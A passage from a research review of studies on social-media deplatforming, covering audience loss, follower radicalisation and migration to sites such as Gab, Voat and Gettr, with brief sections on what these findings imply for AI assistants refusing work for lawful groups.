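The Twitter results of Jhaver and colleagues fit this pattern. Relative to the unbanned accounts, the number of people tweeting about each man for the first time fell by 65% to 77%, while established supporters' tweeting fell by at most 19%. But the supporters' figure counts their tweets on every subject, not just those about the banned man, so a supporter who stopped tweeting about Jones and tweeted about other things instead would appear unchanged.

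*Subdued but unbroken* gives more direct evidence about committed followers. It examined over 12 million tweets posted between August 2017 and September 2019 by about 9,000 supporters of the Proud Boys, an American far-right group. Twitter's ban on the group did little to reduce the supporters' cohesion and may have prompted them to seek wider networks. They apparently did not need the group's account to stay in touch. However, existing supporters could have remained close-knit even if the group stopped attracting new ones.

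The larger losses among famous people also fit the conjecture if fame brings in more casual viewers. But Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people who watch radical videos on YouTube mostly seek them out, so casual viewers may be a smaller part of the audience there than common sense suggests. Their study does not give separate estimates for each platform.

### Accounts that came back

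If a ban works by reducing exposure, attention should recover when the account returns. Of the 165 bans in Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' data, 55 were temporary, and attention to these people showed no clear recovery compared with attention to those banned permanently. The researchers suggest that people who return may behave more cautiously to avoid another ban. *I'll be back*, a 2021 study of restored Twitter accounts, gives some reason to doubt this. It found that the emotional tone of their tweets was similar before suspension and after restoration, though tone is only a rough guide to whether someone is breaking the rules.

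Another possible explanation is that viewers formed new habits during the ban. Attention might also have faded without the ban, in which case the 63% estimate partly measures that decline. The interval for temporary bans is wide, so there may also have been a substantial recovery that the study was too small to detect.

Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, announced an amnesty for banned accounts in November 2022, which provided a larger test. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported in *Twitter stands to make up to $19m a year from ads* that ten restored accounts drew 2.5 billion views during its study. Restored accounts can evidently reach a huge audience, but without figures from before the bans, we can't tell whether these accounts regained their earlier audience.

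The white nationalist streamer Nick Fuentes is a more recent case. Musk decided to restore Fuentes's account on X (formerly Twitter), Kampeas reported in *It is better to have anti whatever out in the open*. In a December 2025 broadcast recorded in Media Matters' *Nick Fuentes credits social media platforms and their supposed policy reversals*, Fuentes named looser enforcement as "the number one thing" behind that year's growth. He said that Instagram had stopped deleting clips of him around January and that in May YouTube had left up a show he had appeared on. *Nick Fuentes' Instagram takeover* (Little, 2026) describes followers cutting his broadcasts into clips and posting them in bulk, which drew millions of views. These clips reach people who have never looked for Fuentes, and a ban removes that kind of exposure.

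Fuentes has an interest in claiming that only censorship had held him back. The size of his audience is also uncertain. The Washington Times reported in December 2025 that he had 1.1 million followers on X, but that the Network Contagion Research Institute thought his engagement there was probably inflated. Of the accounts that repeatedly retweeted him soon after he posted, 92% were anonymous.

Much of the attention was hostile, too. Blue Square Alliance, which tracks antisemitism online, counted more than 2.5 million mentions of Fuentes since January 2021. The two largest spikes followed his 2022 dinner with Trump and Kanye West and the September 2025 theories that one of his supporters had murdered the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The overwhelming majority of reactions in both spikes denounced Fuentes. If a study measured influence by mentions, his influence would appear to peak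 during these spikes.

A new YouTube pilot lets some banned creators request another channel at least a year after losing the old one. Researchers could compare creators who return with similar creators who are still waiting. YouTube decides who is eligible, so the groups would differ in some ways, but the comparison would still be better evidence than individual success stories. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

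### What carries over to AI refusals

An AI refusal leaves a group's existing audience in place, so the 63% fall in searches can't be used to estimate the effect of a refusal, even if the figure is scaled down.

The result is also a doubtful guide to how a ban would affect most advocacy groups. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues excluded 23 organisations from their data to concentrate on individuals. An organisation can have several spokespeople, a mailing list and a membership, so it may depend less on any one account. Many groups are also closer in fame to the people with 100 Wikipedia views a day, for whom the estimated effect was smaller.

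The evidence is more relevant when the refused work would itself expose people to the group. Fuentes's followers reach casual viewers by producing large numbers of clips, and a group without such volunteers might want AI to make them. If an assistant refused and the group posted fewer clips, fewer strangers would come across the group. The size of the loss would depend on how many of the refused clips the group didn't make some other way.

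## Do the followers left behind become more extreme?

A ban that shrinks an audience could still do harm if the people who remain become more radical. That depends on the type of follower. Casual followers tend to see and post less hateful material after a ban. The most committed may post more of it at first, but in the most detailed study this reaction faded within two months. A small minority become much more hostile, as may people who lose their own accounts and continue on a less moderated site. Nearly all the evidence concerns hate groups and abusive forums, so it may not apply to the followers of a lawful think tank or campaign.

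### The edge and the core of an audience

In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) studied six occasions when Facebook removed the leadership of a hate organisation. Each time, the company removed several hundred core members at once to make it harder for them to find one another again under new accounts. The study followed a sample of 26,359 people from the six audiences, defined as people who, in the month before the removal, had interacted with the removed members or seen more than four of their posts.

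The removals happened on different dates, so audiences that had not yet lost their leaders served as the comparison group. Thomas and Wahedi say the dates depended on when Facebook's investigators finished gathering evidence, not on what the audiences were doing. The comparison was important because hateful content spiked when the George Floyd protests began during the study.

After Facebook removed leaders, the average audience member saw about half a hateful post less per day, a drop of about a tenth from the usual 4.9. Part of this drop was in hateful content from people Facebook had not removed. Audience members also interacted less with one another. They posted slightly less hateful material, but they posted less of everything, so the hateful share of their posts did not change.

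These averages combine opposite reactions. People who had recently seen none of the leaders' posts went on to see and post less hateful content. The quarter who had seen the most went on to see and post more of it, and interacted more with the rest of the audience. But when Thomas and Wahedi extended the data from 44 days to 73, this group was also seeing and posting less hateful content than expected from the comparison group's trend.

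The early backlash is less certain than the average fall because it did not appear under one of the alternative statistical methods the researchers tried. The later improvement may have happened because the closest followers moved their hateful activity to another site, where the researchers could not see it. Thomas and Wahedi argue that these followers had nowhere else to go, because otherwise they would have left Facebook at once instead of becoming more active there, but the followers may have needed a few weeks to find the organisation elsewhere.

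Both authors worked at Meta, which owns Facebook and had carried out the removals, so their employer had an interest in the result. Outsiders cannot fully check the result because Meta does not share the data on individual users. But working at Meta let the authors see what people viewed as well as what they posted, which outside researchers can almost never do.

Casual followers matter most to an advocacy group because it could still win them over. In the Facebook study, these followers improved because they lost contact with the organisation. An AI refusal does not break that contact, so there is no reason to expect it to produce the same improvement.

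### Reddit's bans of whole forums

Reddit has several times closed abusive forums but let their members keep their accounts, so researchers could see how the members behaved elsewhere on the site. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) examined two forums that Reddit closed in 2015. One, r/fatpeoplehate, mocked overweight people and had more than 150,000 subscribers. The other was a violently racist forum with more than 20,000.

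The researchers compared the forums' members with similar users elsewhere on Reddit. To measure hate speech, they used software to pick out the 100 words most distinctive of each forum, then read examples and kept the words that people mostly used hatefully, 18 for one forum and 23 for the other. More members than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate words by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

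The 80% may overstate the change in people's attitudes. Some of the words distinctive of a forum are slang, which members have less reason to use once the forum is gone. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) also object in *Can hate speech be banned online?* that the analysis included posts in the banned forums, where hate speech stops when the forum closes. They may be mistaken, since they make the same objection to a later study that counted only comments posted elsewhere.

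That later study covers Reddit's June 2020 ban of about 2,000 forums, including the pro-Trump r/The_Donald and the left-wing r/ChapoTrapHouse. In *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2025) followed 16,540 regular members of the 15 most popular banned forums for seven months before and after the ban. They compared them with a similar number of users from three large forums about news, politics and general questions.

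In the seven months after the ban, 15.6% of the members posted nothing on Reddit, compared with about 2% of the comparison group. The share of members who posted nothing was 10% for r/ChapoTrapHouse and 24% for r/The_Donald. Some of these people may have returned under new names, which Reddit makes easy. Among those who stayed, the average toxicity score fell by 4.1%. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same ban that had no comparison group, found a 6.6% fall.

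Di Lizia and Shevchenko studied the same ban using nearly every public comment on Reddit in 2020 and found a more favourable result. Members of the banned forums used about 20% fewer slurs elsewhere on Reddit. Their slur use also fell relative to other people in the same discussions, so a move to politer forums doesn't explain the drop. The reduction came from right-wing users, who posted fewer homophobic, transphobic and antisemitic comments.

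The two research teams disagree about whether people left. Di Lizia and Shevchenko found no mass departure, and the most active members posted 10% more comments elsewhere on Reddit than they otherwise would have. Both teams could be right if some members left while others posted more. The increase came from users of left-wing forums, which fits the low rate of departure from r/ChapoTrapHouse.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from closing the forums. Reddit introduced a site-wide rule against hateful content on the same day, and people who used slurs had the most reason to worry about it. In Di Lizia and Shevchenko's data, slur use fell about as much among people who had posted in the banned forums occasionally as among those who had posted there heavily. They conclude that whether someone had any contact with such a forum matters more than how much. But the same pattern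 would appear if the new rule had made all these users more careful.

### How an average can hide a minority

Average toxicity can fall while some people become much worse, and it can fall simply because the angriest people leave. An invented forum of 100 people shows both effects, with toxicity scored from 0 to 1:

| | People | Score before the ban | Score after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the site | 15 | 0.30 | none |
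| Stay and become slightly milder | 80 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Stay and become much more hostile | 5 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Average of everyone present | 100, then 85 | 0.164 | 0.136 |

Average hostility falls by 17%, mostly because 15 followers left, and they may be just as hostile elsewhere. Among the 85 who stayed, the average fell by only 2.5%, from 0.140 to 0.136. Five of them became about 70% more hostile, but small improvements among the other 80 outweighed those increases.

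The Reddit figures follow this pattern in a milder form. Before the 2020 ban, members who later left averaged 0.167 and those who stayed averaged 0.147, for a combined average of 0.150. After the ban, the people still posting averaged 0.141. About a third of the fall from 0.150 to 0.141 came from departures. Cima and colleagues avoid this error in their 4.1% figure by comparing the same people before and after.

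Some people got worse. About 5% of those who stayed, or roughly 700 people, had scores that rose by more than 0.1. Both papers describe this as an increase of more than 70%, but that figure compares the rise with the group's typical score of about 0.14, not with each person's own starting score. Someone who went from 0.30 to 0.41 would be included, although their score rose by 37%.

The ban probably did make a minority of users more hostile, though others would have become more hostile anyway, and a few angry comments can sharply raise the average for someone who posts rarely. In the comparison forums, about 0.2% of users changed by more than 0.25 in either direction. The share was higher in most of the banned forums and reached almost 6% in r/GenderCritical, though increases did not outnumber decreases there. The pattern also held when Cima and colleagues looked only at people who posted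 steadily throughout.

The two estimates of the overall fall also fit this explanation. The 6.6% figure uses the median, the score of the person in the middle, which a few extreme cases hardly affect. The 4.1% figure is smaller because it uses the mean, which large increases among a minority pull up.

This minority had limited influence on Reddit. Most people whose toxicity changed sharply posted about as much as before, and the angriest did not get extra approval from other users. Only 16% of those who stayed became both more toxic and more active, while 38% became less toxic and less active.

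*The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) provides data that researchers could use to check whether other bans produce a similar minority. The data cover 25 moderation actions on Reddit between 2015 and 2023, with 38.7 million messages from 339,125 people. Activity fell after nearly all of the actions, but this is weak evidence that the actions caused the drop, because the data include only people who had been active beforehand. The study of the three influencers' supporters on Twitter had the same problem. Cerulli and colleagues did not measure changes in toxicity.

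### People who lose their own accounts

The strongest evidence of radicalisation comes from people whom a platform banned, rather than from their followers. In *Banned* (2021), the political scientist Tamar Mitts identified 30,444 people with accounts on both Twitter and Gab, a site that is popular with the far right and removes very little content. Twitter suspended 2,200 of them between September 2020 and February 2021, and 745 of those were posting on Gab. Mitts trained software to score posts for hatred of various groups and support for white supremacy, then combined the results into an index from 0 to 10.

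The banned users' posts on Gab became more hateful, but the size of the increase depends on the comparison. The percentages below are relative to their average before the ban, and each covers the whole period since the ban:

| Banned users compared with | Increase over 30 days | Increase over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves before the ban | 21% | 17% |
| All users whom Twitter did not ban | 10% | 6%, not statistically significant |
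| Unbanned users who had posted similar amounts of hate speech on Gab | 17% | 11%, borderline |

Part of the first row reflects the election and the attack on the Capitol, when hate speech rose across Gab. The other two rows should remove that general rise, but perhaps not completely. Many of the suspensions came in late September 2020 and early January 2021, but Mitts assigned the unbanned users random dates. If those dates were spread more evenly, some of the anger of January 2021 would look like an effect of the bans.

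In a later article with the political scientist Jack Snyder, Mitts reported that banned users posted more than three times as many hateful posts on Gab. This figure is much larger because it reflects the number of hateful posts, while the index measures how hateful the average post is. People who can no longer post on Twitter may do all their posting on Gab, which would raise the count even if their views stayed the same.

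Ali, Saeed and colleagues, in *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, also found a hostile minority among people who lost their accounts. They compared posts on Twitter before suspension with posts by the same people on Gab afterwards, and concluded that about 60% became slightly less toxic and 20% became much more toxic. Those shares come from comparing the overall spread of scores on each site, so they don't show how each individual changed. The study also had no comparison group, and people may write differently on Gab whether or not Twitter has banned them. In Mitts's data, the average post scored 1.1 on Twitter and 3.1 on Gab.

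The banned users reached far fewer people on Gab than on Twitter. In Ali and colleagues' sample, they averaged 7,764 followers on Twitter and 167 on Gab. A ban can therefore make a user both more extreme and less influential.

When an AI refuses to help a group, the people most like these banned users are the group's own staff. A refusal might annoy them, and psychological reactance, the urge to resist a restriction, might harden their views. But the banned users also spent more of their time among extremists on Gab, which may explain much of the change. A web designer who switches from Claude to a rival assistant doesn't join a new community.

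### Twitter users after January 2021

Most people on Twitter in January 2021 neither lost an account nor belonged to a hate group's audience. Buntain and Snegovaya used the news sites such users linked to each day to measure changes in their political views, and could do this for 793 survey respondents. In a basic check, the measure's averages ranked the survey's seven groups in the right order, from very liberal to very conservative.

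The links users shared became more partisan immediately after Twitter's mass suspensions, by about the difference between the Washington Post and the more left-wing HuffPost. Liberals and conservatives also moved further apart. Within a few weeks, users returned to their earlier level of partisanship, and they kept moving towards the centre during 2021. Before the suspensions, they had been getting steadily more partisan. Matched Reddit users became less partisan straight after the attack on the Capitol and showed no later trend.

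The lasting change on Twitter was therefore towards moderation, though Buntain and Snegovaya warn that they haven't proven the suspensions caused it. The result also covers only people who kept posting. A quarter of the 1,778 accounts in the sample were no longer active by April 2022, and the missing users were more likely to be conservative. If some had left in anger and become more extreme elsewhere, the study would have missed it.

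Buntain, Innes and colleagues (2023) found a similar short-lived rise in toxic language on Twitter and Reddit after the January 2021 deplatforming, while Gab became more toxic. TRAILS reports that several kinds of hate speech stayed elevated on Twitter. New users were flooding into Gab at the time, so Gab's average toxicity may have risen because of who joined and not because existing users changed.

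Twitter's ban of Donald Trump is a closer test of what happens when people lose a leader. Di Lizia and Shevchenko cite research by the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, who found that Trump's followers became less toxic after the ban.

### What toxicity scores miss

Software that scores toxicity learns from comments that people have labelled as rude or acceptable. The leading tools largely agree. Cima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the scores that Google's Perspective and the open-source program Detoxify gave to 10,000 Reddit comments. This agreement shows that the tools measure roughly the same thing, but they measure a comment's tone rather than how extreme its views are.

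Followers can become less toxic in tone while their views become more polarised. Cima and colleagues describe earlier research on r/The_Donald, which Reddit restricted before banning it. After the restrictions, members became less active and less toxic, but they also became more politically polarised and shared less accurate news. The restrictions would have looked successful if researchers had measured only toxicity.

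People may also change their words to avoid punishment. Thomas and Wahedi note that members of a removed organisation have to alter their language if they return to Facebook, and a researcher's list of slurs will not include a new code word. Most of these studies also leave out private messages.

The software could also make the opposite error and count ordinary political talk as hate. In Mitts's study, the words that best predicted support for white supremacy included "#maga" and "#trump2020", and the words that best predicted hatred of Asians included "coronavirus" and "pandemic". The software performed well on posts that research assistants had labelled, but a banned user who started posting more about the election or Covid could still have scored as more hateful.

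Toxicity scores would not help much with a group like Heartland, because a polite article that misstates climate data would score near zero. To learn whether the group's followers were becoming more extreme, researchers would need to survey their beliefs or, like Buntain and Snegovaya, track the sources they share.

### Hate crime and other offline harm

The most serious worry about a hostile minority is that some of its members will become violent. Ali and colleagues point to the man who posted antisemitic messages on Gab just before murdering eleven people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018. Mitts notes that, after mainstream platforms had banned many of their accounts, activists used Gab, Parler and the message board 4chan to promote the event that led to the storming of the Capitol. These cases show that people can organise or announce violence on small sites, but not that bans caused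 it, because the same people might have done the same things while still on Twitter.

Changes in average toxicity are a poor measure of the risk of violence. Violence is so rare that a few more attackers among 14,000 Reddit users would barely change the group's average. The Reddit and Gab studies also do not link accounts to anything their owners did offline.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko cite two studies by Müller and Schwarz, which found that hate on social media contributes to hate crime by spreading and amplifying extreme opinions. If so, removing hateful material from a large platform could prevent some violence even if a few users become angrier.

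Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which threatens platforms with fines over hateful content, lets researchers study this question across a whole country. Di Lizia and Shevchenko report that Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2023) found that Twitter became less toxic in response to the law. That does not by itself show that there were fewer attacks. To estimate the effect on crime, researchers could use difference-in-differences, comparing places where many people used far-right social media with places where few did.

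If moderation reduces hate crime, it does so by removing abuse that people would otherwise have seen. Refusing ordinary work for a lawful group, such as designing a conference website, removes no abuse, so evidence about moderation doesn't show that refusing such work would reduce hate crime.

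## Where does the activity go after a ban?

After a ban, some of the activity moves to another site, and the most committed followers are the most likely to move with it. The new audience is usually far smaller than the old one, though it may post as much and still bring in much of the money. How many people move depends partly on whether they have another site ready to join and how strongly they identify with the group.

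### Video makers on BitChute

In *Does Deplatforming Work?*, Klinenberg (2024) studied far-right video creators who used both YouTube and BitChute. YouTube removed them at different times, which let Klinenberg separate the effect of a removal from general trends. After a removal, a creator's weekly Bitcoin revenue rose by 30% and views on BitChute rose by 50%. These gains were smaller than the losses on YouTube, so the bans still reduced creators' total views and revenue.

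The 50% increase in BitChute views sounds large because audiences there were small to begin with. In Klinenberg's 2022 working paper, which covered 79 creators, the extra BitChute views equaled only 5.9% of the views lost on YouTube. By these figures, a creator with 1,000 weekly BitChute views would gain 500 there and lose about 8,500 on YouTube. Averages across creators don't combine quite this neatly, but the YouTube loss was clearly many times the BitChute gain.

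Income fell much less than audience. According to the working paper, gains in Bitcoin made up for about 65% of the revenue lost from YouTube. A banned creator could therefore lose most of their audience but only about a third of the income that came with it, probably because donors are more committed than casual viewers and more willing to follow. An advocacy group funded by donations might likewise keep most of its staff after losing most of the people who used to come across it by chance.

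These creators were well prepared for a ban because they already had Bitcoin wallets and BitChute accounts. Creators without such alternatives would probably recover less. But Bitcoin is only one way to give, so these creators may also have received donations that the study did not count.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also found that BitChute could not make up for the reach lost on YouTube. They checked 11,198 YouTube channels over 22 months in 2018 and 2019 to see which had disappeared, then looked for the banned far-right channels on BitChute. *The Unintended Consequences of the Removal of Terrorist Content* (Whittaker and Craanen, 2025) reports that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser analysed 20 channels that had moved. Channels generally drew far more views on YouTube, although some grew on BitChute. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser warned that the move also gave banned figures a place to regroup and perhaps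 become more radical. Whittaker and Craanen share this worry. They accept that removals expose fewer people to recruitment, but think those who reach the new site may end up among more extreme people.

Justin Lane, founder of the company CulturePulse, objects on the website Mythos that counting only a banned person's own channel misses most of the audience. Lane argues that Alex Jones's reach grew after his removal, because his appearances in other people's videos and podcasts drew far more views than his own channel ever had.

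Guest appearances matter, but Lane gives no figures, and a fair comparison would count all of Jones's appearances before and after the ban, since he could also appear on other people's shows before it. The study of 165 bans partly avoids this problem by measuring Google searches, since someone who discovers Jones on a podcast may look him up whoever hosted the interview. Searches fell sharply on average, but searches for Jones may not have followed that pattern. The objection may be stronger for an advocacy group, which can send several spokespeople to other people's programmes.

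### Two forums that built their own sites

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) followed two Reddit communities to websites their leaders had set up. Members of r/The_Donald moved after Reddit stopped most of them from posting in February 2020. Members of r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, moved after Reddit banned the forum in November 2017.

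The researchers fitted a trend line to the 120 days before each move and another to the 120 days after. At the point of the move, daily posts dropped by 55% of their earlier average for The_Donald and 73% for Incels. The totals for the whole period give a different impression:

| | The_Donald, before | The_Donald, after | Incels, before | Incels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People posting | 80,002 | 38,510 | 18,088 | 2,270 |
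| Posts and comments | 2.95 million | 2.67 million | 358,000 | 411,000 |

The new Incels site had an eighth as many people as r/Incels but 15% more posts. The 73% drop is still correct, because r/Incels had been growing quickly and was well above its average when Reddit banned it. The new site started lower and then grew at about the same pace. After four months, its daily posting had almost returned to the level just before the ban, but was well below what it would have been if the earlier trend had continued. Posting on The_Donald's site also recovered, but much of the recovery came in a surge after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. When the researchers left out those weeks, the recovery disappeared.

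The loss of people, especially newcomers, lasted longer. Based on the fitted trends, the number of newcomers fell from about 225 a day to 10 for Incels, and from about 215 to 137 for The_Donald. The true declines were probably larger, because old members who chose a new username counted as newcomers.

Posts per person rose mainly because the most active members were the ones who moved. The researchers could match 8,651 members of The_Donald and 286 members of Incels who had kept their usernames. On Reddit, the matched members of The_Donald had posted more than three times as much as that community's average member, and those of Incels 16 times as much. After the move, they typically posted about 40% less on The_Donald's site and 30% less on the Incels site. The busiest quarter cut back the most, which is evidence against the idea that the ban energized a committed core. As with the influencers'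 supporters on Twitter, some of the fall would probably have happened without the ban.

Toxicity rose on The_Donald's site but did not change significantly on the Incels forum. Among posts on The_Donald's site that mentioned favourite targets such as Democrats, the toxic share jumped by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier average. It then drifted down, but with no clear decline among the matched members. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that toxicity rose because Reddit was no longer moderating the site. If so, some members may have been posting what Reddit would previously have removed, without changing their beliefs.

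### A conspiracy forum and a hate forum

*Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) compares two forums that Reddit banned, r/fatpeoplehate in 2015 and r/GreatAwakening in September 2018. Voat, a Reddit clone, was the obvious destination for members of both. r/GreatAwakening was the largest Reddit forum for QAnon, a theory that a secret cabal of powerful child abusers conspired against Donald Trump.

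The researchers counted everyone who had posted in each forum during the six months before its ban and estimated what they did next. Their counts give these shares:

| After the ban | QAnon forum | r/fatpeoplehate |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit and did not join Voat | 29% | 65% |
| Used both Reddit and Voat | 29% | 15% |
| Left Reddit for Voat | 20% | 4% |
| Left Reddit and did not join Voat | 22% | 16% |

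QAnon supporters were five times as likely as r/fatpeoplehate members to abandon Reddit for Voat. Those who left posted 11.3 messages a month on Voat, compared with 7.0 for those who kept using Reddit, and the busiest 1% posted more than they had before the ban. Most people from both forums, however, posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit. The share of their messages that were toxic rose from 28% to 36% for QAnon and from 25% to 35% for r/fatpeoplehate.

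QAnon supporters also rebuilt more of their old social ties than r/fatpeoplehate users did. Monti and colleagues treated two people as connected if they had commented on the same post, and found that 16.7% of these connections reappeared on Voat for QAnon and 9.4% for r/fatpeoplehate. Some connections will reappear by chance when the same people move to a new site, so the researchers randomly reshuffled the comments 10,000 times to estimate how many. The QAnon figure was well above that level, but the r/fatpeoplehate figure was not.

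Monti and colleagues think the difference lies in what the forums meant to their members. QAnon was part of its supporters' identity and gave them shared theories to preserve, while mocking overweight people was more of a pastime. Behaviour on Reddit fits this explanation. Among the users studied who stayed on the site, 70% of the QAnon supporters posted in r/The_Donald, but only 6% of the former r/fatpeoplehate members posted in a forum on a similar theme.

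But Voat had also changed between the two bans. In 2015 it was a small site, and the influx from Reddit crashed its servers. By 2018 it was larger and already had several QAnon communities, as Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*. Some members of r/fatpeoplehate may have stayed away because Voat barely worked. With only one forum of each kind to compare, nobody can separate the effect of a shared identity from that of a better destination.

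The estimates also assume that the extra people who joined the matching Voat community in the six months after a ban came from the banned forum. This assumption is weaker for QAnon, whose supporters on other sites might have gone directly to Voat. If many did, the share of forum members who moved was lower than estimated.

### The effect on Voat's other users

Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, measured activity in the matching Voat communities for 90 days before and after several bans. Posts and comments rose from 180 before the r/fatpeoplehate ban to 46,750 after it, and from 3,727 to 36,051 around the QAnon ban. They also rose from 369 to 2,048 around the 2019 ban of r/CringeAnarchy, a forum that mocked people's embarrassing behaviour, but that increase began before the ban.

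Ahmed warns against using talk about migration to measure migration itself. After the r/fatpeoplehate ban, the share of Voat messages about moving from Reddit fell from 3.8% to 0.6%, because conversation about everything else grew much faster. Software was also bad at finding such talk. The strictest keyword search missed most messages about moving, and only about a fifth of the messages it flagged were about moving.

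A surge in users on a new site may not last. Tomašević and colleagues studied six general-interest communities on Voat, including those for gaming, technology and funny posts. The number of regular users peaked at 11,267 just after the 2015 ban and later settled between 2,000 and 3,000.

The communities also became more hostile, with their average toxicity score doubling from about 0.12 in late 2015 to 0.24 in mid-2018 before levelling off. Voat's community for funny posts averaged 0.23 over the whole period, compared with 0.13 for its Reddit equivalent, but the two sites' technology communities were almost equally toxic.

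Newcomers seem to have changed the tone because there were so many of them. They made up most of the active users, but in most months fewer than 5% of them became as well connected as the top tenth of existing members. The kind of forum Reddit had banned also seems to have mattered. Members of loosely organised forums spread into Voat's general-interest communities, while tight-knit groups such as QAnon mostly stayed in their own.

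Tomašević and colleagues say they cannot show that Reddit's bans caused these changes. Toxicity rose gradually, and its turning points did not coincide with particular bans. The researchers also counted everyone who arrived after a ban as part of the influx, wherever they had come from. Voat advertised its light moderation, which would have attracted some abusive people anyway. If the bans did contribute, they also harmed people who had joined Voat to discuss video games.

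### Banned Twitter users on Gettr

*The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) studied Gettr, a network similar to Twitter that opened in July 2021. It compared 454 verified Gettr users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who still had Twitter accounts. On an average day, 53% of the banned users were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of the others. Users with both accounts had mostly stayed on Twitter, where 69% of them were active on an average day.

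The two groups posted about similar subjects and shared an audience on Gettr, so losing Twitter probably explains much of the gap. But the people Twitter bans may also post unusually often. Mekacher and colleagues could not see the banned users' old tweets, so they do not know how much of that activity resumed on Gettr.

Gettr had more trouble keeping users who could still use Twitter than users Twitter had banned. The podcaster Joe Rogan joined Gettr in January 2022, after Twitter suspended the congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene, and a wave of new users followed. Rogan criticised the site and left within ten days. Half of the non-banned users who joined that month were inactive after 68 days, compared with 216 days for those who joined when the site opened. Rogan's departure also prompted many longer-standing users to leave, but banned users who had joined at the start did not leave any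 faster.

Moving to a less moderated site does not always make people ruder. People who used both Twitter and Gettr were less toxic on Gettr, perhaps because most of their political opponents were on Twitter. A like-minded audience may provoke less abuse but also contain fewer people to persuade.

An alternative platform with few daily users might still help people to organise in a crisis. Gettr's Portuguese-speaking users became more closely connected just before supporters of Brazil's defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed government buildings in Brasília in January 2023. But the data do not establish that Gettr caused the riot or that Twitter's bans did.

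### Followers who kept their accounts

Banning someone may lead their followers to visit alternative platforms, even though most of those followers keep their own accounts. Wei and Yang (2025), in *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites*, tested this with the desktop browsing records of 12,400 American Twitter users. The records cover 1 January to 18 February 2021, except 6 and 7 January, which Wei and Yang left out because the attack on the Capitol had disrupted normal browsing.

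Twitter use did not change immediately after the company banned Trump on 8 January, but it declined slightly over the following weeks. Visits to 28 alternative sites, including Gab, BitChute and the news site Breitbart, rose by 6% and then fell back. People who started using the alternatives more did not generally use Twitter less.

It is uncertain how quickly the rise in visits faded. Wei and Yang's fitted lines show visits returning to the pre-ban trend in about eight days, but that trend rests on only five days of data, three of which were New Year's Day and a weekend. Visits took more than five weeks to fall back to their level just before the ban. The rise was small and temporary by either measure. The records leave out phones and tablets, where people do much of their social media browsing.

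The change was much larger among committed conservatives. Use of alternative social networks rose by 8.9% among people who had visited a strongly right-leaning news site and by 12.3% among those who had viewed at least ten pages on such sites. The alternative networks were not among the sites that gained the most use from readers of left-leaning news.

Strongly right-leaning readers also made fewer visits to alternative news sites such as The Epoch Times and The Gateway Pundit. Wei and Yang suggest this was because Twitter's wider suspensions had removed posts linking to those sites. If so, bans can reduce the audience of allied publishers that still have their own accounts and websites.

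Trump's ban also came amid many others. According to TRAILS, people who expected to lose their accounts posted directions to places where the discussion could continue. Interest in Gab rose on Twitter, Reddit and Google. Interest in Parler had been rising too, but people almost stopped sharing links to it once it lost its hosting and went offline.

### Spillover back to Reddit

People who use both an alternative platform and a mainstream one may bring habits from the first back to the second. In *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms*, Russo, Verginer and colleagues (2022) identified 1,478 people who posted on both Reddit and a new site after Reddit restricted or banned their forum, which was r/The_Donald, r/Incels or r/GenderCritical (a feminist forum opposed to transgender rights). The researchers matched each person with a member of the same forum who had behaved similarly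 before the ban but did not appear on the new site.

Toxicity on Reddit rose whether or not people also used a new site, but it rose more among those who did. The extra increase was 23% for The_Donald, 41% for GenderCritical and 20% for Incels. Former members of r/The_Donald and r/Incels who used both sites also did a growing share of their Reddit posting in similar forums. The evidence on toxicity is weaker for Incels, because a second analysis found no sign that the gap between the two groups widened from week to week.

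Russo and colleagues conclude that taking part in the new sites made people more antisocial on Reddit. The timing partly supports this, since the gap grew faster after about eight weeks, when most of them began posting on the new sites. But the gap had started to grow before then, perhaps because some people were reading the new sites without posting, or because the angriest members were the most likely to join. Matching people on their earlier behaviour cannot rule out the second explanation if their anger grew after the ban.

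The people identified as having moved were only about 2% of the roughly 70,000 regular forum members in the data, though others probably moved under new usernames. Even if the effect is real, it may be too small to cancel the general improvement that other researchers found on Reddit after its bans.

### Why some communities move successfully

Having somewhere ready to go helps a banned community stay together. In 2019, months before they needed it, the moderators of r/The_Donald set up a backup site where members could reserve their Reddit usernames, and advertised it at the top of the forum. In January 2021, Gab, BitChute and Parler all welcomed people whom larger platforms had banned, according to Buntain and colleagues. But a destination can disappear, as Parler did, or lose its appeal, as Gettr did for many of those who had followed Rogan there.

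Leaders help a banned group move by telling everyone to go to the same place. The moderators of r/The_Donald and r/Incels each backed a single new site. Trump had no social network of his own in January 2021, which may partly explain why so few Twitter users changed their habits after his ban. Rogan's brief stay at Gettr suggests that a leader can also draw people away from a new site.

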